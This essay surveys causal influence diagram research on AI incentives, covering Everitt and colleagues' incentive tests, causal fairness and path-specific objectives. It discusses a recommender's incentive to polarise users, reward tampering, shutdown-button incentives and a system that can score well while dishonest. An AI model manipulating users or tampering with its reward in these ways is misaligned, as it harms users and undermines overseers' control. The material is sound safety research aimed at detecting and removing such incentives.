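Howard defined value of information in 1966. In a causal graph, a variable X has it for a decision D if the agent can reach higher expected utility with an arrow from X to D than without one. The test relies on d-separation, the standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows the variable in the middle. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if the agent knows that effect or something further downstream. The forecast is informative because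 the weather affects both the forecast and the state of the grass, while no such route connects the newspaper to the grass.

An agent can ignore an observation that fails this test and still act optimally. Everitt and colleagues therefore delete the arrow from each useless observation to the decision before testing for response incentives and value of control. If they kept the newspaper's arrow, a path would run from newspaper to sprinkler to grass, and Mr Jones would appear to have a reason to control newspaper deliveries. The last test in the table does not need the deletion because it concerns only what is downstream of the decision.

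A decision-maker has a response incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision in some circumstances. Mr Jones has one on the weather, even though he never observes it directly, because a change in the weather changes the forecast and therefore his decision. Designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button but not on a person's race, since an incentive on race implies that every optimal policy is unfair by a counterfactual definition of fairness.

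Value of control, which Ross Shachter described in 1986, measures what the agent would gain if it could choose the function that determines X. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, but he can't, so value of control is a poor guide to what he will try to do. The group's early definitions, from 2019, had a similar weakness. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that they gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could do so. It proposed a narrower concept, which the 2021 paper calls the instrumental control incentive.

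For the exact definition, let o be what the agent observes, and let X(d) be the value X would take if the agent made some other decision d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision continued to have all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some d. Everitt and colleagues explain in their post that this is like giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

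In Pearl's terminology, which *Agent Incentives* cites, an instrumental control incentive on X is a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X. Such effects depend on the baseline, which here is the optimal decision. Pearl imagines a patient who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin. The indirect effect is zero when the baseline is "no drug". But if a doctor's reward is the patient's recovery, the optimal decision is to prescribe the drug. With that baseline, taking away the aspirin would prevent the recovery, so the doctor has an instrumental control incentive on aspirin.

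Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a variable fails the test, the incentive cannot exist under any functions compatible with the graph. This holds for instrumental control because changing the decision can't affect X if no path leads from the decision to X, and changing X can't affect utility if no path leads from X to utility. Completeness means that if a variable passes, the incentive exists under at least one set of compatible functions, so nobody could devise a stricter test using the graph alone. A causal graph can therefore rule out an incentive or show that one is possible, but an analyst needs to know more about the functions to establish that the system has it.

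### The content recommender

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user, based on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions shape the user's later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions determine how often the user clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to make clicks more predictable by polarising users.

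If the reward is the number of clicks, every variable in the diagram has a directed path to utility, so the system could value control over all of them, even the user's original opinions, which it cannot change. The posts can affect only the user's later opinions and the clicks. The path from posts to later opinions to clicks meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

Invented click rates show how the incentive arises. Suppose a calm user becomes angry after a series of inflammatory posts but stays calm after a series of calm ones.

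| Invented click rates | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 30% | 10% |
| Inflammatory posts | 20% | 50% |

Calm posts would get clicks 30% of the time. Inflammatory posts would get clicks 50% of the time, because the user would be angry by then, so the optimal policy is to show them. If the user saw the inflammatory posts but had the opinions they would have had after calm ones, the click rate would fall to 20%. This drop of 30 percentage points is due entirely to the change in the user's opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

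Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the example, the model would predict clicks on 30% of calm posts and 20% of inflammatory ones, so the system would show calm posts. In the new diagram, no arrow leads from the user's later opinions to the reward, so making the user angry doesn't increase the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

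The redesign works only if the model correctly predicts what the original user would do. Suppose the developers trained it on logs from users already angered by earlier posts. It would predict 10% for calm posts and 50% for inflammatory ones, and the recommender would go back to inflaming people. The graph would still contain no path from the current user's later opinions to the reward, so the test would find no incentive to change them. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

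Even without the incentive, the system can still change opinions as a side effect. A user who already liked inflammatory posts would get more of them and might become angrier. The definition deliberately excludes side effects that do not increase the agent's utility. Path-specific objectives, another approach from the same group, train an agent to ignore effects along chosen paths.

### Two groups prove the same theorem

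Decision analysts had shown by 1998 that the test for value of information was sound. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove it complete in 1999, but according to Everitt and colleagues, they had shown only that an observation was statistically related to utility. Such an observation may not improve decisions. For example, Mr Jones might learn from a frost warning that his grass will suffer equally whether or not he waters it, which would change what he expects but not what he should do. Everitt and colleagues completed the proof by constructing, for any graph that passes the test, a case in which the observation leads to better decisions.

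*Agent Incentives* says in a footnote that two papers from 2020 "independently discovered" this completeness result after Everitt's group had posted a preprint online in 2019. Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University co-wrote both 2020 papers. One, with Junzhe Zhang and Daniel Kumor, is the imitation-learning paper that a LessWrong member cited to Shpitser. The other, with Sanghack Lee, is about where an agent should intervene and what it should observe, and it includes a test for useful observations when an agent makes several decisions. The claim of independence comes from Everitt's group, which also gets the credit for being first, but the dates support that credit.

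The three papers started from different problems. Everitt's group wanted to know which information a trained system would use. Imitation learning raises the related question of which information a system needs when it copies an expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example. A driver watches the tail light of the car ahead and always accelerates or holds back correctly. A drone films the cars but does not record the light. A system that copies the driver's actions from the footage will accelerate half the time, as the driver does, but it will be right only half the time because it cannot see the light.

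Everitt's group clearly read the Columbia group's work. *Agent Incentives* cites both parallel papers, and its proofs use a rule about interventions from a 2020 paper by Juan Correa and Bareinboim. There is less evidence that the Columbia group cited Everitt's. When Bareinboim and colleagues introduce influence diagrams in their 2026 survey, they cite Shachter, Lauritzen and Nilsson, and Koller and Milch, but not Everitt's group. This is only one passage in a long survey, so it is weak evidence of neglect. Everitt's group had also built on Shachter and on Lauritzen and Nilsson, which makes it less surprising that the two groups arrived at the same theorem.

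### What the analyst must already know

All four tests require someone to draw a causal graph first. Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. If they are right, every rival method needs such assumptions too. Everitt and colleagues add that developers often know part of the graph because they chose the system's inputs and objective. This helps less with the parts of the graph that describe the rest of the world. A recommender's designers know that they are rewarding clicks, but they would have to find out whether posts change opinions and whether opinions change clicks. The graphs are also awkward to use when the causal relationships themselves change over time.

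Recent work automates part of drawing these diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph, based on a breakdown of what the decision-maker values. Each variable that contributes value of its own gets a utility node, with arrows from that variable and from its direct effects. Someone must still supply the causal graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds a causal influence diagram of its own task, consults it before acting, and revises it after seeing what happens. The paper cites Everitt's work but uses the diagram for its original purpose, which was to help a decision-maker decide. The method's usefulness for safety depends on whether the model identifies the causes correctly.

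The analysis also assumes that the agent is what Carey and colleagues call "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A real system may not be, because of limited computing power or the way it learns. Even a perfect optimiser can be unpredictable if several policies tie for the best score. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe a weather-reporting system that can get the best score whether or not it is honest. The response and instrumental control tests concern what all optimal policies have in common, so they cannot be used to predict which one training will produce.

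The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. If making users angry raised the click rate from 30% to 30.1% rather than to 50%, the recommender's graph would look the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in both the paper and the post. A developer with limited time would want to know which of many possible incentives matter, and to find out would have to estimate the effects or test the system.

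In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) calls the approach "descriptive" because it analyses a given graph instead of measuring whether an incentive changes behaviour. In an experiment with 240 runs, two language models and 60 tasks, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Developers therefore cannot assume that a system will respond to a reward just because someone tells it about one. This result does not contradict Everitt and colleagues, who analyse incentives that come from the training objective.

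### Christiano's objections

In *AMA*, a question thread that opened on the Alignment Forum on 30 April 2021, Christiano said he thought it was a good idea to apply causal incentives analysis to reinforcement learning systems, and valuable for researchers in that field to think formally about incentives. But he doubted that the analysis could provide real assurance of safety, and he was somewhat more excited about research on the theory of learning. He warned that all his answers in the thread were half-baked and that some concerned work he did not know well.

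Even if the framework could detect every incentive, he expected it to find problematic control incentives in most of the systems people want to deploy. A test that almost every useful system fails would not work as a filter, so developers would need to understand in detail how a particular system responds to its incentives. He was less sure they would need a general framework for that.

Christiano also thought the framework missed important incentives. If one agent predicts what will happen in the world, and a second agent chooses the actions for which the first makes the most favourable predictions, then together they have an incentive to manipulate the world. But the second agent's reward is the prediction, which is complete before the agent's action has any effect. No path runs from its action through the state of the world to its reward, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive.

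Ryan Carey replied that he basically agreed on the facts but drew a more favourable conclusion. He accepted that an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable that does not cause its reward, and wrote that the group was starting to study "side-effect incentives" for such cases. He also agreed that analysts sometimes need to know which way an agent will push a variable. Carey later worked on the broader concept of an impact incentive, which covers influence both as a means to utility and as a side effect.

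Carey thought it infeasible to remove control incentives from every variable. He wanted to choose particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive to control them or why that is impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility could justify putting resources into other approaches. This reasonably answers the complaint about filters, because a system can fail the test for many variables and still pass it for the few that matter most. But Carey conceded that the group had not engaged much with safety problems in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into doctoral theses.

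Everitt replied separately to the two-agent example. He wrote that multi-agent incentive analysis was meant to handle it, and that he was "pretty confident" the group would have a good account. The group's later post describes the same structure in actor-critic learning, where, by the single-agent test, the actor has no incentive to control the state of the world, although it behaves as if it had one. Jørgensen and colleagues addressed this puzzle in 2026, five years after Christiano raised his version of it.

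### Several decisions and several agents

An analyst can sometimes reduce a larger problem to a single decision, either by holding every other decision rule fixed or by treating an agent's entire plan as one choice. Treating the plan as one choice works only if there is a single agent, and it makes it impossible to tell which step an incentive belongs to. Holding the other rules fixed is often unrealistic because other agents adapt. For example, if you can see an opponent's hand in a card game and the opponent knows it, they may stop placing the bets you hoped to win, and you may end up worse off. The value of information can therefore be negative when there are several agents.

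Everitt and colleagues report in the post that they have a complete test for value of information when one agent makes several decisions and remembers enough about the earlier ones. For problems with several agents, they suggest that the single-decision tests remain valid if no other agent changes its decision rule in response to the hypothetical change under study. That condition would fail in the card game and in many cases that matter for safety, such as when a system and an overseer adjust to each other.

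The formal models for several agents also have roots outside alignment. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) traces them to the multi-agent influence diagrams of Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, which give each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Hammond and other members of the working group combined these diagrams with structural causal models to produce structural causal games. Sebastian Benthall also co-wrote the group's post on incentives, so the new paper shares an author with the group's work as well as citing it.

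Benthall and Lujan extend the single-agent model to meet the needs of economists. Their models can limit which actions are available, as when a consumer can't spend more than they have. An analyst can also split a model into parts and solve them one at a time. In their two-period example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much to save, and the savings are the only link between the periods. The analyst first solves the second period for each possible level of savings, then uses the result to solve the first.

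The paper then lets the model repeat over time and represents memory as part of the model, instead of assuming that the agent draws rational conclusions from everything it has seen. An agent might be penalized for using memory or thinking time. This relaxes the assumption of a perfect reasoner, though the agent still makes the best decisions it can within its limits. The paper leaves models with several agents, and methods for fitting the models to data, to later work.

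The Columbia group has its own causal account of games. In a 2025 report, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim let players act at each level of Pearl's hierarchy, so a player can follow instinct, choose deliberately, or take the instinct into account when choosing. In *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, Thumm (2026) extended this to games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and tested whether the extra options made the players better off than in the standard theory. Thumm also cites Hammond's work on structural causal games.

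In 50 randomly generated games and 50 runs of games designed to favour causal reasoning, the players' combined payoff was always the same as in the standard solution. Leaders chose to follow instinct in 96% of cases, but they took the same actions they would have chosen deliberately. Thumm attributes this to the follower always making the best response to the leader's action, which gives it no reason to care how the leader chose that action.

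This comes close to assuming the result. Thumm recognises this but replies that any theory in which all players respond optimally to one another will have the same limitation, so models of AI agents should allow for persistent failures to respond optimally. One hundred small games are not enough to support the paper's broader claim that theories of rational choice are "fundamentally incompatible" with any advantage from causal reasoning. The result also does not affect the single-agent incentive tests, which are meant to predict what an agent will do, not to make it better off.

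## What passed between causal fairness research and alignment?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions about loans, jobs or bail treat people justly. Alignment researchers borrowed a causal definition from them, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different race, sex or other protected group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. Take a person with sensitive attribute A = a and other recorded traits X = x. A prediction Ŷ is fair to this person if

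P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. With a structural causal model, an analyst can check this in three steps: infer the person's background factors from the record, set the attribute to a′, and recompute everything downstream.

Withholding a sensitive attribute from a system can make it less fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race, even if it never looks at race. If race adds a fixed amount to a driver's preference for red, an insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract that amount and base the price on aggression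 alone.

A prediction is always counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the attribute does not affect. This is restrictive, since race can affect where people live, study and work. In 2018 Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, who pointed LessWrong's readers to the fairness literature, published a more permissive approach that forbids the attribute's influence along some causal paths and allows it along others. A well-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. They treated a direct effect of gender on admission as unfair, but an effect through the applicant's choice of department as fair. Someone has to decide which paths are fair, because this cannot be read from the causal graph.

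### When training favours unfairness

Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness applies to a decision rule that already exists. Everitt and colleagues asked when training would favour an unfair rule. They proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when it has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to changes in the attribute.

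In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the graph, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their grade. Gender affects none of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students from North High average 70 and students from South High average 60. An accurate predictor predicts 60 for a South High student. Suppose also that this student would have gone to North High if their race had been different. The prediction would then have been 70. Every optimal predictor uses the school and is therefore unfair with respect to race.

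Gender is one of the predictor's inputs, so a badly designed predictor could discriminate by gender. But there is no response incentive on gender, because gender carries no information about grades here and an optimal predictor doesn't need to use it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest dropping high school from the predictor's inputs, which removes the incentive on race. In their small example, this leaves only gender, and the most accurate prediction is then the same grade for everyone, which doesn't help a university choose applicants. A real university would have other inputs, but for each one that race affects, it would have to choose between accuracy and removing the incentive. The remedy is also fragile. Knowing an applicant's race would now improve the predictions, so the system would have an incentive to use any new input that happened to correlate with race.

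The theorem also implies that no fair policy is optimal when there is a response incentive on race. A developer who insists on fairness must therefore accept a lower score on the objective, or change the objective or the system's inputs. By contrast, designers want a system to have a response incentive on a shutdown button.

Everitt and colleagues drew on causal fairness research. They cite Kusner's group for the definition of counterfactual fairness and Nabi and Shpitser for path-specific effects, and they leave an incentive test for path-specific fairness to future work. They also thank Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa for feedback. Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher, had published a method for path-specific counterfactual fairness in 2019.

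### Fair labels and unfair predictions

Ashurst and Chiappa then wrote a paper with Carey and Everitt. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, examined the belief that unfair models come from unfair data. A system learns to predict labels, such as whether past applicants passed a test. They compared the gap between two groups in the predictions with the gap in the labels, and called the difference introduced total variation:

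|E(Ŷ | A = a₁) − E(Ŷ | A = a₀)| − |E(Y | A = a₁) − E(Y | A = a₀)|.

If it is positive, the system has widened the gap.

In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, based only on whether they studied mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Among men, 80% studied mathematics, compared with 20% of women, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that must predict "pass" or "fail", and is scored on accuracy, does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 points. If the model instead outputs probabilities and is trained to minimise squared error, it will predict 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, and its average predictions for men and women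 will differ by only 1.2 points.

Reporting probabilities is not always enough. In a second example, men and women are equally musical and do equally well in the final test of a music course. The model's only input is the result of an initial test, which all highly musical men pass but only 90% of highly musical women do. Among the less musical, 5% of each sex pass. The model gives anyone who passed the initial test a 90.5% chance of passing the final one, and anyone who failed it about 10%. Its average prediction is about 52% for men and 48% for women, although half of each group will pass the final test.

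Ashurst and colleagues proved that, with squared error and similar penalties, training can favour a wider gap only if the model lacks the sensitive attribute and could predict better with it. This is the condition for value of information from *Agent Incentives*, and one of the new proofs adapts a construction from that paper. Giving the model the attribute removes the incentive to widen the gap. In the music example, a woman who failed the initial test gets 14% instead of 10%, because the model can allow for the test's bias, and the averages for men and women become equal. But a woman who passed might reasonably object, because she gets 90.3% instead of 90.5%.

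This remedy is for gaps that the model adds. The grades in the university example already reflect unequal schooling, so a predictor that knew each student's race could reproduce the whole racial gap in grades without adding to it. Everitt and colleagues removed an input in that case to keep the effect of race on schooling out of the prediction. A developer has to decide whether the labels are fair before choosing between the two remedies.

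Ashurst and colleagues also found a problem with judging fairness path by path. Suppose reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model trained to predict these scores from the degree alone will give mathematics 5.6 and statistics 4.4. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but all of it now runs through the degree, which looks like a legitimate criterion. Methods that restrict the effect along unfair paths, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, therefore risk moving the unfairness onto a path that someone has labelled fair.

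It is less clear how often this matters. For each of two tests, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met their graphical conditions. The gap widened by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models scored on right and wrong answers, and in 16% of those with better-behaved penalties. Most models that met the conditions had no appreciable problem, so a developer would still need to measure the gap.

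### How fairness researchers received the result

At least one later fairness paper, *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), cites Ashurst and colleagues. Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* (2024) is closer to their work. It studies what happens when a company turns predicted probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. In its opening example, a company has hired 49% of women and 51% of men. An automated system that hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50% will hire every man and no woman, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. Ashurst and colleagues had used almost the same numbers two years earlier and warned about cut-offs, but the 2024 preprint cites neither them nor Everitt's group.

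The two papers also overlap in their mathematics. Plecko and Bareinboim show that the best probability predictor, given the sensitive attribute and the other variables in their model, has the same group differences as the true outcome. Ashurst and colleagues had already proved this for the total difference. Plecko and Bareinboim prove it separately for direct, indirect and confounded effects, then calculate how much applying a cut-off to the predictions adds to each. They call this an "entirely new causal decomposition", and nothing in the earlier paper contradicts that. They also draw a legal distinction that Ashurst and colleagues did not. A court might let an employer use a job-related trait that differs between groups, but forbid it to magnify the difference by applying a cut-off.

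Citing the earlier work would have changed the account of who noticed the problem first, but probably not the new theorems. Plecko and Bareinboim may have found the effect independently, and it is unclear from their paper whether they knew of the earlier one. Ashurst and colleagues did credit Bareinboim's work, taking their measure of group differences from his 2018 paper with Junzhe Zhang.

In a larger study of the wider communities, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keyword and looked at who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The separation is less sharp by another of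 their counts, in which 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller left out citations because they consider them a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Their study therefore can't show how much safety and ethics researchers read each other. Also, "ethics" in their data covers far more than causal fairness. Still, their finding fits the history of *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, in which a few people who knew both subjects made the connection.

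### Three objections to causal fairness

Some critics doubt that race can be a cause in the required sense. Statisticians have a slogan, "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a different race. It is also unclear whether the change would include different parents or a different childhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone applying the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

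One reply is to study perceived race instead, which researchers can change. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions experiments that did this by changing the name on a job application. This makes the question precise but narrower, because changing a name shows how an employer treats two otherwise identical applications, not how race affected the applicant's schooling, which is the effect at issue in the grade-prediction example.

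A second objection is that nobody can check counterfactuals about individuals. Suppose half of each group gets a high score on a test, and an employer hires the high scorers. In one causal model, group membership has no effect on anyone's score. In another, everyone who scored high would have scored low as a member of the other group, and vice versa. Both models fit the data, and even a randomised experiment could not distinguish them. Yet the hiring rule is counterfactually fair under the first model and unfair to everyone under the second.

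The example also bears on a dispute about whether the causal definition adds anything to demographic parity, the simpler rule that a system should treat the same share of each group favourably. One paper's title called counterfactual fairness "basically demographic parity". The later *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) takes the opposite view. The employer satisfies demographic parity under both models but counterfactual fairness under only one, so a system can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair.

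Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that specifying the functions in a causal model is a strong assumption. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach by arguing that it makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. It helps that critics can then dispute a particular arrow in a graph, but they may be unable to settle the dispute with data. Another response is to require approximate fairness under several plausible models. This protects against choosing the wrong model only if the right one is among those considered.

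Nilforoshan and colleagues raised a third objection to enforcing these rules. They imagined a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores, can admit a limited number, and values both graduation and diversity. They proved that, under mild conditions and for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy obeying any of several causal fairness rules is worse than some alternative that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer. These decision-makers all want more graduates and none dislikes diversity, though they may disagree about how much diversity matters. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping the rule.

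Counterfactual fairness had an extreme result, requiring the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been in the other group. Nobody's chance exceeds 90%, so all of those people must have a chance of exactly 90%. If a change of race could have led to any test score, those people include everyone in the other group. Applying the rule to the rest of the first group gives them 90% too. With a limited number of places, the college would have to admit students by lottery, lowering the common chance until the class fits.

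The lottery result depends on race affecting different people's scores in different and unpredictable ways. If race changed every score by the same number of points, the college could remain fair by setting cut-offs that differed by that number, much as the insurer could subtract race's effect on the liking for red cars. The result also does not cover versions of path-specific fairness that compare broader groups of applicants, including Nabi and Shpitser's, although Nilforoshan and colleagues find that policies satisfying those versions usually still do worse than an unconstrained policy.

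The theorem also does not cover everyone with an interest in the decision. An applicant who would get in only by lottery gains from the rule, and someone who values equal treatment in itself may accept fewer graduates in exchange for it. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who supports causal fairness because they expect it to help a disadvantaged group.

### Did the borrowers answer the objections?

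Everitt and colleagues published before Nilforoshan's group, and their theorem already implied that fairness can reduce accuracy. They took a response incentive on race as a reason to redesign the system, whereas Nilforoshan and colleagues took such losses as a reason to doubt the definition. *Agent Incentives* does not discuss whether race can be a cause. Developers may know part of the causal graph because they built the system, but that part does not include the effect of race on schooling. Everitt and colleagues note that their approach would work with other definitions of fairness, so their incentive analysis does not depend on this one.

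Ashurst and colleagues were more careful. They warned that defining group membership poses many practical and ethical difficulties, citing critics of causal accounts of race, and called the step from a causal effect to a moral judgement "far from resolved". Their main results also avoid the first two objections, because an analyst can measure the gap in average predictions without imagining anyone's race to be different, but their path-specific results do need such counterfactuals.

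More recently, researchers have applied the definition to language models. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a testing framework that generates variants of a prompt and compares the meaning of the model's answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the definition to alignment training. It cites Kusner and colleagues, argues that standard reward models and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, do not enforce the property, and proposes training objectives that do. *COFT* (2026) instead applies a local version of the definition while a model writes out its reasoning.

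Working with prompts largely removes the first objection. A researcher can change "he" to "she", run the model on both versions and compare the answers, as in the job-application experiments. The researcher doesn't have to guess how the model would have responded.

But the definition changed when alignment research adopted it. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the attribute does not cause. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* varies the demographic words while "preserving all other content", including details that the person's race or sex may have influenced. If the university asked a language model to predict grades, this test would change the student's stated race and leave the high school unchanged. A model that relied entirely on the school would pass, although it would be unfair by the original definition. The paper states the change openly, so it is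 an adaptation rather than a misreading, but the test is weaker than the original definition.

To apply the original standard, someone must work out what else about the person would have been different. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which seeks fairness by altering a network's activations, accepts that such counterfactuals are unobservable and that the true causal model generally cannot be validated. It responds that fairness should hold approximately across plausible causal models. It also suggests language models as a possible source of the missing causal knowledge, since they have learned from so much text. That is risky here, because a language model that has absorbed stereotypes could rely on them when estimating what the person would otherwise have been like.

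Enforcing even the weaker rule can harm users. A patient's sex is sometimes relevant to medical advice, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would serve some patients badly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* calls for similar "task-relevant behavior" instead of identical text, but developers must still decide which differences between answers are justified.

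## Can an agent be trained to disregard some effects of its actions?

To apply path-based fairness rules like Nabi and Shpitser's, an analyst has to separate the effect along one causal path from the rest. Pearl gave a general definition of these path-specific effects in 2001. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used it to train agents that gain nothing from manipulating chosen parts of the world. The paper cites Pearl and the medical literature but none of the fairness papers. Carey made that connection later, in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), describing how fairness researchers came to write rules about causal pathways and asking whether safety researchers could specify controllable AI in a similar way.

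### Blocking a path

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate the definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their simplified account it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Leaving out the headaches, let x be the drug, p pneumonia, b antibiotics and y survival:

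p = f(x, u₁), b = g(p, u₂), y = h(x, p, b, u₃).

The researcher first picks a reference value x*, here "no drug", and works out b*, the antibiotics this patient would take under x*. The next step is to block the arrow from antibiotics to survival by putting b* into the last equation, whichever treatment the patient gets:

y = h(x, p, b*, u₃).

The path-specific effect is the difference in y between x and x* in this altered model. The same method works for any graph. Each equation uses the new values along open arrows and the reference values along blocked ones, while the background factors u stay the same.

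A hypothetical patient would die without AZT. With AZT, the patient gets pneumonia, takes antibiotics and survives, so the total effect is a life saved. If we block the antibiotics arrow, the patient still gets pneumonia but dies without antibiotics, so the effect of AZT along the remaining paths is zero.

Pearl noted that this operation differs from do(X = x), because it changes what a mechanism responds to instead of fixing a variable. One of his examples is a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor acted as though the firm had not made it.

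### Treating part of the world as out of reach

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt apply this idea to what they call delicate state, a part of the world that an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing it, and for which designers find it hard to write a reward. A user's political beliefs are an example, since designers may think it wrong to rank beliefs and so cannot reward some over others. In other cases, the law forbids deliberate influence, as with the price of an asset, or the agent could alter the mechanism meant to punish it.

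Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the course the delicate state would have taken after the default. The agent then chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward. The rest of the world responds to a, but the delicate part develops as if the agent had chosen ā. The expression has the same form as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a patient who takes a drug but keeps the aspirin intake they would have had without it. Because no path now leads from the action through Z to the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

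The agent can still change Z by accident, so the objective makes it safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right spots but withstands fumbling and even being used as a mallet.

Designers also have to choose the default for Z. The most principled option is to simulate how Z would evolve under a policy they trust. They could instead write a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its current value. Whichever they choose, the substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

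Several earlier safety proposals fit this pattern:

| Proposal | Delicate part | What the agent's score uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The reward function that would have developed under a default policy |
| Current reward function | The reward function | Today's reward function, applied to future states |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | Feedback on a separately sampled action |
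| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model of the preferences, learned beforehand |

The last row is the redesigned content recommender from *Agent Incentives*. The first three rows concern reward tampering, and Everitt and colleagues say that researchers first developed these solutions without formal causal analysis. The causal account added a common explanation of why they work and identified stability as an assumption that the earlier papers had not acknowledged.

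The closest forerunner was a forum post, Taylor's (2016) *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which used Pearl's do-notation to formalise an idea of Chris Olah's but cited no source from the causal literature. A commenter found a flaw. Suppose someone tosses a coin, an AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and a button is then pressed if the coin landed heads. The AI earns a reward for a paperclip if the button is pressed and for a staple if it isn't, so it should look at the coin. Because the button in its hypothetical world depends on a fresh toss, Taylor's agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever object carries the larger reward.

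The path-specific definition avoids this flaw by keeping the background factors the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. A coin that landed heads in the actual world also landed heads in the hypothetical one, so an agent that sees heads will expect the button to be pressed. In Pearl's terms, this agent reasons about a counterfactual, whereas Taylor's reasons about an intervention.

### A person on the path

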